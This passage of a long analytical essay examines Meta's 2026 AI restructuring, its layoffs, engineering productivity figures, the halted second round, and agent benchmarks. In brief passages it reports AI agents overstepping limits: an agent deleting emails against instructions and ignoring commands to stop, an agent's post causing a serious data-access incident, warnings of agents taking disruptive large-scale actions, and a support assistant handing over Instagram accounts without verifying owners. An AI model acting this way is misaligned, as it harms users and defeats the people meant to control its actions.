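Finally, the calculation assumes that headcount stayed constant between the two periods. If the relevant teams had grown by 5%, output per person would have risen by about 30%, and they could have matched their earlier output with 23% fewer people than a year before. If they had already lost 10% of their people by the time Meta took the measurement, output per person would have risen by 51%, and they could have done so with 34% fewer. Meta has not published those teams' headcount, so correcting for it could raise or lower the estimate.

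None of these corrections brings the figure near 60%. But 36% is an average, so some teams may have gained much more. A team that maintains simple internal tools could conceivably have reached 2.5 times its old output per person, and the 60% scenarios may have been meant for such teams. Executives were also planning for November and could expect better agents by then. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against deep cuts across the company than against such cuts in a few selected teams.

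The calculation also leaves out the cost of the AI. Orosz estimates that the 60.2 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though he thinks Meta probably paid far less, perhaps somewhat over $100 million. Even $100 million a month is $1.2 billion a year, enough to pay for 3,000 employees at $400,000 each.

A 36% gain in one year is still a very good result for a company of Meta's size. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* describes the productivity gains as falling short because it compares them with what the company had hoped for. A company that wanted to build more with its existing staff would have considered the same figures excellent.

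### What Meta told investors

Meta's public statements about engineering output were more positive and less precise. On the earnings call in late January 2026, chief financial officer Susan Li told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents. She said it had risen 80% in a year among the heaviest users of AI coding tools. In April she spoke of "accelerating" output from Meta's engineers.

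Li did not define output. If she meant code changes, Bosworth's 220% would fit her claim of acceleration. There is little sign of acceleration if she meant features, because a 36% rise in user-facing changes would be about 30% per engineer if the number of engineers had grown by 5%. Her statements may be accurate, but an investor could not have learned from them that code was growing so much faster than the product.

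Her figure of 30% would support a 23% cut with output held level, close to the result from Bosworth's figure. Even the 80% gain would support only a 44% cut. The 80% gain is also a poor guide to what other employees could achieve, because engineers with a lot of suitable work have more reason to use the tools heavily. Their output might have risen faster than average even without the tools.

### The warnings in March and April

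In March, well before Bosworth's post, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" that they linked to the growing amount of AI-generated code. An internal post in April described AI agents without enough oversight taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

The first warning was about code that might fail after release, and the second was about agents that act directly on Meta's systems. For example, an engineer who needs to free up storage might check a few old folders and delete them one by one. An agent with the same permissions could delete thousands within a minute, based on one wrong assumption about what "old" means. A reviewer can catch bad code before release but may learn of a bad deletion only afterwards.

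In March, an AI agent's post had already led to a security incident that gave people access to data they should not have had, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta rated it Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

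A month earlier, Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, said that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted her emails against clear instructions and ignored her commands to stop. The agent wasn't working on Meta's infrastructure, but the April post may have been referring to this kind of incident.

The March warnings came before the May layoffs, so the loss of staff can't have caused all of Meta's reliability problems, though it may have made them worse. Gergely Orosz reports that Meta began moving engineers into training-data work in late April, and that infrastructure and security teams were the most affected, with some losing 30 to 50% of their people. In *The Pulse* in August, he gave a lower range of 20 to 30% for infrastructure and product teams, on top of the layoffs. The higher figures probably describe the teams that lost the most people.

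Time per incident could have risen because experienced people left or because AI had written code that nobody on the team fully understood. Separating these causes requires knowing which months the figures cover. The transfers can explain very little of the rise if the figures end in April, but could explain a lot if they cover May alone.

Meta's figures weaken a common defence of releasing AI-written code quickly. Mitchell Hashimoto, who founded the software company HashiCorp, says some company leaders now think it is fine to release faults because agents will fix them so fast. But Meta's employees were spending more time on each major incident than before, even with agents to help. Orosz also quotes Hashimoto's objection that a system can look healthy on every local measure while becoming impossible to understand as a whole.

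### The theft of Instagram accounts

At the end of May, hackers used Meta's new AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including several high-profile ones. The best known was the inactive Obama White House account. Orosz dates the thefts to 30 May, while summaries of the Reuters investigation place them in June. Orosz does not say how many accounts were stolen.

The assistant could help people who said they had lost access to their accounts, but it did not properly check that the person asking was the owner. This put ordinary users at risk as well as famous ones. According to Orosz, Meta seems to have noticed the problem only when users complained on social media. It fixed the fault on 1 June and began an internal investigation.

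The thefts are loosely connected to the problems that infrastructure teams had warned about, although Cornelißen presents them as the moment when those problems became visible to the public. The teams had warned about AI-written code and agents acting on Meta's systems. The assistant was a product for users that had too much power and too few checks, a flaw that human engineers could also have built into it.

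Orosz makes a more specific case for a link to the staff cuts. Based on conversations with people inside Meta, he reports that Instagram's Trust and Safety team had lost around half its staff, including some of its most senior members, to layoffs and training-data work. He also reports that, in the two months before the thefts, engineers often released AI-written changes that only another AI had reviewed. He writes that the change that caused the fault "looked like one of these".

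That last claim is the weakest part of his account, since he doesn't say that anyone confirmed who wrote or reviewed the change. The staff losses are a more plausible reason for the slow detection than for the fault itself, because a team that has lost half its people can easily miss an alarm or fail to set one up. But even this explanation relies on unnamed sources, and a full team might also have missed a flaw in a new product.

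Orosz also notes that Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, announced his departure on 2 June, the day after the repair. He suspects that Rosen had warned against weakening the security teams and that Meta's leaders had ignored him. He offers no evidence, and executives often arrange a departure weeks before they announce it. Orosz had also heard that several infrastructure and security teams in the UK would lose nobody after all, following the consultation that precedes layoffs there. Meta may have realised that those teams were short of people, or the consultation may have worked as intended.

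Establishing whether the cuts played a part would require knowing when the faulty change entered Meta's code, who or what had reviewed it, and how many people were monitoring account security at the time. Meta published an explanation and an apology after a seven-hour outage in 2021, but by mid-June 2026 it had published neither for the stolen accounts.

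## Why Meta called off the second round

Zuckerberg stopped planning for the second round before Andrew Bosworth posted his figures on code and features, and before hackers used Meta's support assistant to steal Instagram accounts, so several popular explanations of the decision rely partly on events that had not happened yet.

### The evening of 19 May

By Tuesday 19 May Meta had finished preparing the first round. Janelle Gale, the head of people, had announced the 7,000 transfers the day before, and some of those employees had already moved. The layoff notices were due to go out early the next morning.

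TechSpot reported that Zuckerberg met senior executives that night and halted planning for November. It is unknown which executives argued for the change, or why.

Zuckerberg stopped work on the second round before anyone had settled its size, but the first round went ahead. On Wednesday Meta laid off about 8,000 people and notified the remaining employees it was transferring. Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees* quotes a technical writer, laid off after nearly four years, who wrote that Meta had let their "whole entire 'function'" go.

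In his memo to staff that day, Zuckerberg called AI "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes". He evidently still believed in the technology, though he may have come to doubt the timetable for Project OT.

The table separates what executives could have known on 19 May from what came later.

| Explanation | By 19 May | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents disappointed | Warnings about reliability in March; a post in April about disruptive agents | Instagram thefts (from 30 May); Bosworth's figures (early June); Zuckerberg's admission (July) |
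| Staff revolted | Elephant pictures, flyers, a petition with more than 1,000 signatures | Outburst at a livestreamed meeting and Bosworth's remark about morale (both June) |
| Plans leaked | Reuters' reports in March, April and May | Reuters' investigation (August) |
| Investors had doubts | A higher forecast for AI spending | Negative free cash flow (third quarter) |
| Not every scenario was meant to go ahead | Two rounds on the schedule | Meta's statement (August) |

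### Disappointing agents

Many outlets blamed the technology. The headline of People Matters' *Meta layoffs*, for example, has Zuckerberg stopping the second round "after AI underperformed".

Bosworth's figures fit this explanation even though he posted them in early June, after the decision. They can include at most about two weeks of data from after the decision, and executives may have seen earlier versions. The Reuters article *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* also reported that internal data already suggested by 19 May that agents were falling short. In July, Zuckerberg admitted that progress had been slow over at least the previous four months, more than half of which came before the decision.

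The figures would have given executives a good reason to drop a large second round while keeping the first. The May layoffs and transfers left the average team with 81% of its former members. If each of them delivered 36% more user-facing changes than a year earlier, the team could lose only about 9% of its remaining members before its output fell below the old level. The human-resources executive's projection implied a larger cut than that.

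But the warnings that certainly came before 19 May were about reliability and oversight, not productivity. Executives could have tightened controls on agents and still believed that agents saved a lot of work.

November was also six months away, long enough for agents to improve. In July Zuckerberg still expected the benefits within three to six months, between October and January. If he was that hopeful in July, the agents alone were probably not why he gave up on the November round in May. He could have let the planners keep working and decided in the autumn. Disappointing results explain why he might have wanted a smaller or later round, but not why he stopped the planning that night.

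### The staff revolt

Zuckerberg knew about his employees' anger by 19 May. Employees had posted their elephant pictures in reply to executives' messages, and others argued openly with company leaders about having their computers recorded, as Paul reported on the eve of the layoffs. Staff spent another month "on edge" after Gale confirmed the cuts on 23 April, in the words of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026).

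Employees also tried to organise. TechSpot reports that these efforts "gained traction" but gives no numbers, so their scale is unclear.

Meta's half-year Pulse survey, which asks staff how they feel about the company, is the only broad measure of morale. The favourable score fell from 74% to 55%. If all of the roughly 67,500 people who remained after the first round had answered, the 19-point drop would represent about 13,000 of them, many times the number who signed the petition. The other 45% were not necessarily hostile, because such surveys usually let people give a neutral answer.

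The published accounts don't establish when Meta ran the survey. "Half-year" suggests the middle of 2026, and Politis writes only that morale fell "over the period". If Meta ran the survey in the spring, Zuckerberg may have had the result, or part of it, when he met his executives. If Meta ran it in June, the people answering had just watched 8,000 colleagues leave, and the fall was partly a result of the first round. The score is therefore good evidence that morale was poor by the middle of the year, but weak evidence about the decision.

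Some of the best-known protests came too late to have influenced Zuckerberg. The outburst at the livestreamed meeting happened in the second week of June, according to Raw Story's *'Gulag': Revolt ignites against Mark Zuckerberg inside Meta's massive AI unit* (2026). Bosworth admitted the same month that morale was among the worst it had ever been. Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, then publicly offered jobs to Meta's "neglected" employees and promised to match or exceed their snack budgets, according to Free Press Journal's *X's Nikita Bier Poaches Distraught Meta 'Data Engineers', Offers Exceeding Snack Budgets* (2026).

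It is harder to say how many people resigned. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) mentions departures among the causes of the tense atmosphere, and Meta's headcount allows a rough check. The company had nearly 79,000 employees on 31 December 2025, according to Fox Business' *Meta slashes roughly 700 jobs; layoffs hit multiple teams across the company*, and 75,472 at the end of June. The smaller layoffs of January and March account for between 1,700 and 2,200 of the difference, depending on the source. The May layoffs account for none of it, because those employees were still on the payroll.

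That leaves a net loss of roughly 1,200 to 1,800 people in six months, or about 2% of staff. More people than that must have left if Meta was still hiring, and some were probably dismissed for poor performance. Even so, the figure does not look like a mass exodus, though it can't show whether Meta badly wanted to keep the people who left.

Meta had carried on with the layoffs and the recording software despite the protests, so anger alone did not usually change its plans. But Meta needed the remaining engineers to write training problems and make the pods work. With a second round due in November, they would have spent six months wondering whether they were next, and the best of them could have found jobs elsewhere most easily.

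Engadget suggests that the weak AI results and the backlash together may explain the decision. This is a reasonable guess. An executive might accept a revolt in exchange for a large gain in productivity, or accept a small gain if the staff were content, but would have less reason to accept a revolt for a small gain. But Engadget relies partly on the Pulse survey and the July remarks, and it doesn't show how much either cause influenced Zuckerberg.

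### Leaks to the press

A leak had already forced Meta to announce the first round early. Gale admitted in her April memo, reproduced by Business News Orange County (2026), that this put everyone in "an uneasy state".

The second round had leaked too. Reuters reported in April that Meta was planning further cuts later in the year, so employees knew about the round seven months before it was due, compared with about two months for the first. If Meta had kept planning, it would have had to either confirm the round early, without knowing its size, or refuse to comment until the autumn while more details came out.

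Leaks made the second round more damaging to morale, but they alone don't explain the decision. Meta did not cancel or delay the first round when it leaked, and nobody has produced evidence that Zuckerberg cited the press as a reason.

### Investors' doubts

By 19 May, some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its AI spending. Reuters later cited estimates from LSEG, a financial data company, that Meta would spend all the cash its operations generated that year on AI infrastructure.

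Investors' doubts don't obviously explain why Zuckerberg would cancel job cuts, since investors who think a company is spending too much usually welcome lower costs. The doubts would better explain the decision if investors feared that further cuts would damage the products that earn Meta's money, or if they no longer believed that AI could replace the staff.

Cancelling the round also cost Meta little in the short term. Under the terms it offered in May, people laid off in mid-November would have stayed on the payroll until about mid-January and then received at least 16 weeks' severance, so Meta would have saved almost nothing on their salaries before May 2027.

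The eventual saving would also have been modest. Laying off another 11,500 people would have brought the total to the 25% in the executive's projection and saved $4.6 billion a year, at the illustrative cost of $400,000 each. That is just under 3% of the $162–169 billion in total expenses that Meta had forecast in January for 2026.

Investor pressure is the least supported of the explanations that outlets took from Reuters' list of pressures. Zuckerberg faced less of it than most chief executives would have, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and, as People Matters notes, Wall Street still took a largely positive view of the company.

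### Meta's own account

Meta replied that it never meant to carry out every scenario. That explains why no unit had to lose 60% of its people, but not why Meta's leaders called off a scheduled round. They could have dropped an extreme scenario and still carried out a milder one on the planned date.

Another possibility is that a second round had become less useful because executives had already got most of the people they wanted for training data and other AI work. The statement, which Arise News quotes in full, suggests this because Meta presented the transfers as the outcome of the exercise. Meta has not given this as its reason, and it doesn't account for the cost savings the company also wanted.

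### Why that night?

Zuckerberg may have acted when he did because he had to write to his remaining staff the next day. Reuters had already reported plans for more cuts later in the year, so employees would have taken silence on the subject as confirmation. He could not honestly write that he expected no more company-wide layoffs while his planners were preparing a round for November.

On this reading, low morale made Zuckerberg want to offer some reassurance, and the agents' modest results made the second round easier to give up. This explanation fits the timing better than any single cause does, but it is still an inference. Zuckerberg may have decided days earlier and used the meeting only to tell his executives.

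### The promise of 20 May

"We do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year," Zuckerberg wrote in the memo, a copy of which Paul (2026) reported on in *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta had not communicated as clearly as it aspired to. Employees replied by quoting the words "company-wide" and "expect" back at him, and one wrote, "Things sometimes go 'unexpectedly.'"

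They had spotted the two loosest terms, "expect" and "company-wide". Zuckerberg could revise a forecast without having lied, and Meta could still cut particular teams, as it had done in January and March. The Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg admits mistakes in leaked memo after Meta layoffs* puts the January cut in Reality Labs at about 1,000 people, a third fewer than SiliconANGLE reported. Meta could have repeated both cuts in the autumn and argued that it had kept its word.

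The promise also covers only layoffs. Meta could still push people out as poor performers, as it had in February 2025.

The promise covered only "this year", which barely included the cancelled round, due in November. Making the cuts in January 2027 instead would have delayed them by about two months without breaking the promise.

### The June memo

The promise did not calm the staff for long. On 12 June, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) covered a second memo, which Reuters had seen. In it, Zuckerberg admitted to errors in the restructuring, writing that Meta had "made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". He also repeated that there would be no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

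*Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (Small, 2026) called this a mea culpa, "sort of". The quoted words don't identify the mistakes. In a memo the same month, Bosworth criticised how Meta had introduced the changes, which suggests that executives regretted the execution more than the plan. Neither he nor Zuckerberg is known to have said that Meta had laid off too many people.

Retellings again overstated the promise. The subheading of Small's article leaves out "company-wide" and has Zuckerberg saying that there will be no more layoffs this year. An employee on a small team that Meta wanted to close would have been wrong to rely on that version.

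Meta tried to improve morale in other ways too. Small reports that it planned to increase budgets for offsites (team meetings held away from the office). Bigger offsite budgets cost little compared with a pay rise, and they do nothing about employees' fear of losing their jobs.

### Headcount, November and 2027

Meta's headcount of 75,472 at the end of June was about 4% below its total at the end of 2025, but it included people who were leaving after the May layoffs. Without them, the fall is closer to 15%.

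No company-wide round of layoffs in November has come to light. This is fairly good evidence that there wasn't one, because a company can hardly lay off thousands of people in secret. Reuters learned of the first round two months before it happened. But a single team might lose a few dozen people without any national outlet noticing, and no one could tell from a published headcount whether they were laid off or resigned.

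The reports describe employees' fears of broader cuts in 2027, not a plan for them. Zuckerberg could extend the promise to end the speculation, but he would be committing himself before knowing how much the agents will improve.

### "Betting on people"

In July Meta began presenting its AI plans to the public more optimistically. On July 23, Zuckerberg posted a video advertisement on Facebook in which a narrator says, "we're betting on people, and we like those odds". A person familiar with the work told Axios that the video was part of a broader campaign of advertising and press coverage (*Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*).

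After the Reuters investigation, the slogan looked hypocritical. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) cites the advertisement as a sign that Meta's public message had changed. Politis says the campaign presented Meta as a company that wants to empower workers instead of automating their jobs.

The advertisement was mostly about Meta's users. The narrator talks about the 3.5 billion people Meta has connected and the friends they had lost touch with, over scenes of concerts, snowboarding and laughing children. Axios and Fortune quote no lines about Meta's employees. The slogan was awkward for a company that had just laid off 8,000 people, but it wasn't a promise about jobs.

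In *'Call us whatever the hell you want'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Mara Einstein, a professor of media studies at Queens College in New York, criticized the video for not addressing how AI would affect people when Meta built it into its products. Ana Babic Rosario, a marketing professor at the University of Denver, thought Meta was inviting people to judge its AI by the early days of Facebook instead of its more recent reputation.

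Osmonbekov notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also recently softened their predictions of heavy job losses. Meta's campaign may therefore have had as much to do with the public's growing dislike of AI as with its own restructuring. It began two months after Zuckerberg's decision of 19 May and is weak evidence of his reasons.

Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay is more revealing. It probably appeared in August, since Ortiz links to a 10 August story about Zuckerberg's forecast that superintelligence's legacy would be invention, not automation. He predicted an abundance of jobs but accepted that individual companies might shrink, as they had when technology companies took over from the industrial giants.

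These predictions can both be true. Suppose ten companies employ 70,000 people each, and AI lets each of them manage with 40,000. Total employment falls from 700,000 to 400,000, but it recovers if 60 new companies hire 5,000 people each. The new jobs would not help employees who lose theirs before the new companies exist, or who lack the skills to work there.

The essay also shows that three months after he cancelled the second round, Zuckerberg still thought a company might need fewer people as AI improved, which was the central idea of Project OT. He did not say that Meta would need fewer people, but he had spent the first months of the year planning for that.

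### What survived

Meta kept much of the reorganisation and gave up or softened the parts that had caused the most trouble.

| Part of the programme | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Second round | Zuckerberg stopped the planning on 19 May |
| Pods | At least 11 units had them by June, and parts of Meta still used them in August |
| Transfers to AI work | Meta kept the new units but let some engineers return to their old teams |
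| 50 people per manager | Meta proposed a cap of about 20 in Applied AI Engineering |
| Recording of employees' computers | Meta paused it in June and had not cancelled it by mid-September |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | Meta raised its forecast |

People Matters concludes that the transformation is "on hold, not abandoned", and Engadget writes that Zuckerberg abandoned "or at least paused" the second round. The company-wide job cuts are on hold, as far as anyone outside Meta can tell, but the reorganisation continued in many teams.

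Meta also still wanted more output from the people it had kept. The Next Web reports that in August, Bosworth told employees to stop citing the gains from AI as a reason for time off. In Gergely's judgement, the company has been left with low morale and a culture that has "turned mercenary". Employees who have seen how readily Meta planned to replace them have less reason to stay if another company offers better pay.

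## Whether AI agents could do the work, then and since

### The town hall of 2 July

On 2 July, six weeks after he stopped planning for the second round, Zuckerberg told a staff town hall that agent development had not "accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the past four months. He also said that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, by Paul and Rozen, quotes him from a recording. Zuckerberg expected Meta to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months (early October 2026 to early January 2027).

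Zuckerberg also said the plan was hurried because, when executives began planning in January and February, his "top people" were worried that Meta would not adapt fast enough. This gives some support to Gergely's hunch that fear of nimbler companies motivated the plan, although Zuckerberg named no rival in his reported remarks.

An agent can improve steadily and still fall short of a forecast that assumed its progress would accelerate. Suppose one completes 20% of its tasks in March and improves by five percentage points a month. By July it completes 40%. A planner who had expected the monthly gains to grow from five points to 10, 15 and 20 would have forecast 70%. A company that had cut its staff based on that forecast would be in trouble, even though the agent's completion rate had doubled.

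Zuckerberg had described a delay that he expected to end within months, but some commentators took him to mean that progress had stopped. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said Meta's efforts had "come up against a brick wall", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta’s agentic AI efforts aren’t progressing as fast* (2026).

It is less clear which agents he meant. He could have meant the tools Meta's employees use, the agents Meta was building for the public, or agents across the whole industry. SiliconANGLE connected the remark with consumer products, noting that in January Zuckerberg had told investors about shopping agents, which had still not appeared on Facebook or Instagram by July. But he made the remark while explaining the restructuring, and in the same passage he recalled the optimism about Claude Code, so he was probably thinking at least partly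 of agents that do employees' work.

Zuckerberg's forecast was even vaguer, and The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected* pointed out that he did not specify which products or teams would deliver the benefits. Higher advertising revenue, a popular app or faster engineers could all count as a benefit, but only faster engineers would be relevant to how many people Meta needs.

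At the same meeting, Andrew Bosworth said employees would have to opt in to the Model Capability Initiative, which had recorded their computers, if it returned. He also said a review of the data exposure indicated that no employee data had been included in AI training. If that is right, the recordings had contributed nothing to Meta's agents by July.

### Meta's results since July

Zuckerberg sounded much happier when Meta published its third-quarter results on 21 October. "Our investments are paying off," he said in the announcement, and Meta was "seeing velocity across the board". Revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion. Meta had 66,775 employees on 30 September, 15% fewer than a year before (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is about 700 fewer than remained after the first round, a gap that ordinary departures could explain.

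Revenue per employee was about $967,000 for the quarter, up 48% from about $652,000 a year earlier. This increase does not show that fewer people with AI can do more, because Meta's existing products would keep earning for some time even if nobody improved them. Revenue per employee would also have jumped if Meta had cut the same number of people without giving anyone an AI tool.

Costs are a better test of whether Meta has become more efficient, and they rose faster than revenue. Meta (2026) reported costs of $51.6 billion, up 68%, including a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, costs still rose 36%, to about $41.7 billion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit of $22.9 billion without the charge. That is 11% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew 26%.

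Part of this comes from Meta's capital spending, which was 80% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Gerut also cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

The quarter ended on 30 September, two days before the three-month mark in Zuckerberg's forecast, so its results can't confirm or refute the forecast. The fourth quarter will cover almost the whole period he named, and Meta normally reports it in late January. Even then, good financial results won't show what agents contributed unless Meta publishes other data too. The most useful evidence would be an update to Bosworth's June figures, in which code changes to internal platforms had risen 220% but user-facing changes only 36%.

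### The agents Meta's employees use

Meta's staff still use agents a great deal, but the company has changed which ones they use. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that both companies were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. The number of Meta staff using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 earlier in the year to about 30,000, according to Kanchwala's summary of that report, *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*.

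Meta steered employees to two of its own tools. MetaCode, which only employees can use, had more than 30,000 users by early October. Muse Code, a competitor to Claude Code that Meta launched in August and was testing with outside customers, had more than 6,000 users inside the company. These numbers come from IT之家's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), another summary of The Information's report. One engineer may use all three tools, so adding the numbers would overstate how many employees use agents. The May layoffs also account for some of the fall in Claude Code users.

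The motive for the switch was cost. Meta spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, IT之家 reports, even after half the users had gone. That is about $3,500 per remaining user. At the same rate, Meta would spend about $1.4 billion in a year, more than two-fifths of the estimated saving from the May layoffs. It would also have to pay for the chips and electricity that its own tools need.

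Meta's continued spending on this scale is good evidence that its managers think coding agents help. It doesn't show that an agent can replace an engineer, since each of those 30,000 users is an employee whom Meta also pays.

Unpredictable AI bills also make it harder to plan a smaller workforce around agents. Kanchwala cites a survey, reported by The Wall Street Journal, in which only 11% of nearly 400 businesses could accurately forecast their AI spending. A manager knows fairly well what ten engineers will cost next year. If the team is instead four engineers and many agents, the manager can predict only the engineers' cost as confidently, and that is the smaller part of the budget.

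### Muse, the consumer agent

Meta's clearest success since July has been Muse, a personal AI agent for the public, launched in August. Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expected Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps.

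An account shows that someone was curious enough to try the agent, but not how often they used it or how many tasks it finished. Usage figures would be more informative, but even heavy use would be weak evidence that agents can replace Meta's staff.

Someone who asks an agent to find a hotel chooses a task that seems suitable, sees the result at once, and can try again or book the room themselves if it is wrong. An employer who replaces a member of staff with an agent needs it to handle whatever comes up, including tasks nobody would have chosen for it, and has to pay someone to do the checking that a consumer does for free. A consumer agent can therefore remain popular despite failing fairly often, but the same failure rate could cause serious trouble in a company's payment systems.

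Muse is also expensive to run. Zuckerberg planned to make it ten times more efficient in its use of computing power within a year, and hoped it would be highly profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). His July forecast covered benefits from AI investments in general, so Muse could still make it come true without changing how many engineers, lawyers or recruiters Meta needs.

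### Tests on real work

Outside tests are more useful here because their designers publish the agents' tasks and how people judged the results. Of these tests, the Remote Labor Index most closely resembles a labour market. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

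*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test in which an agent receives a client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with a freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. At the time, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Many of the other projects ended in damaged files, half-finished work or results that looked amateurish.

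Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. That is about 99 of the 240 projects, up from six. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from September, scored about 21%, so the best score roughly doubled within about two months. The agents available to Meta's executives in spring were older than any of these.

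The test leaves out work that depends on talking to a client or cooperating with a team, and each project has a clear end. These choices make sense because evaluators need a finished product to judge, but they exclude much of office work.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job. The AI failed all of his tasks, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of tasks that Epoch then built from its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather the background they needed and use the right tools, and Epoch judged them by the standard it applies to people.

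In October the leading models earned 65% of the available points on average. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 earned about 82%, 17 percentage points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Both results can be true because the average gives credit for partly good work. A report that earns most of the points for its data, charts and layout can still be unusable if it misses the main finding.

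Hong found that models doing research tasks missed the main finding, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent may be a poor judge of when a colleague needs to step in. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is good enough for a company that would have hired a contractor for the task.

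Agents inside OpenAI's own research teams completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, in which someone watches a model being trained for signs of trouble, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

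OpenAI's research tasks are probably closer to Meta's engineering work than freelance animation is. In March, while Meta was preparing its layoffs, agents at OpenAI failed at more than three-quarters of tasks lasting half a working day or less, even though the company's staff know the technology as well as anyone.

Agents have also improved at ordinary computer work, the weakness Meta wanted to fix by recording its employees. OpenAI tested two of its models on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Speed improved more than reliability, and an agent that gets more than a quarter of such tasks wrong still needs someone to check its work.

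Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that in day-to-day software development at Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. That contribution might be a single sentence of instructions or a day of repairs, so the 88% isn't the share of the work that people did. The figures do show that AI can write a high proportion of the code, a target Meta had set for its engineers, while people still take part in most changes.

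### From success rates to staff numbers

An agent that completes 46% of tasks doesn't reduce the need for staff by 46%, because someone has to find out which tasks it completed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt is good, the person has spent half an hour. If it is bad, they have spent half an hour and still need three hours to do the task themselves. With a success rate of *p*, checking time *c* and normal working time *t*, the share of human time saved is

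*p* − *c*/*t*.

Here *c*/*t* is one-sixth, or about 17%. The table applies this ratio to OpenAI's success rates and to the rate a team would need to save 60% of its time.

| Success rate | Where the rate comes from | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | OpenAI's research tasks, March | 6% |
| 25% | Code for running models, October | 8% |
| 46% | OpenAI's research tasks, October | 29% |
| 77% | Needed for a 60% saving | 60% |
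| 79% | Checks on training runs, October | 62% |

On these assumptions, doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% raises the net time saved almost fivefold. In March the agents saved barely more time than it took to check their work, but by October the net saving was more than a quarter of the time the work would otherwise take. This helps explain why people can disagree so strongly about the same technology within a few months. At a success rate of 2.5%, the best on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, checking every attempt would have taken more time than the agent saved.

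The table also shows why a 60% cut could be reasonable in one team and disastrous in another. A team that only checked training runs could save enough time to allow the cut, if those checks fitted the three-hour assumption. A team writing the code that runs the models could save almost no time.

However, the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If a failed attempt still does half of the work, the saving at a success rate of 46% rises from 29% to 56%, and the saving in March was already 45%. If mistakes are hard to find, the saving is smaller, because checking takes longer or faulty work gets through. Both are plausible, since a half-finished program is often a useful start, but an engineer can also spend an afternoon trying to understand why it doesn't work.

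Agents also cost money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports as much as $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, more than the $400,000 assumed here for an average Meta employee. OpenAI runs its own models and pays much less than the list price, but at a company that buys AI from outside, a small team with this many agents could cost as much as a larger team without them.

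### Controlled trials with software developers

A randomised trial avoids most of this guesswork, because researchers measure how long people take. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known one in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

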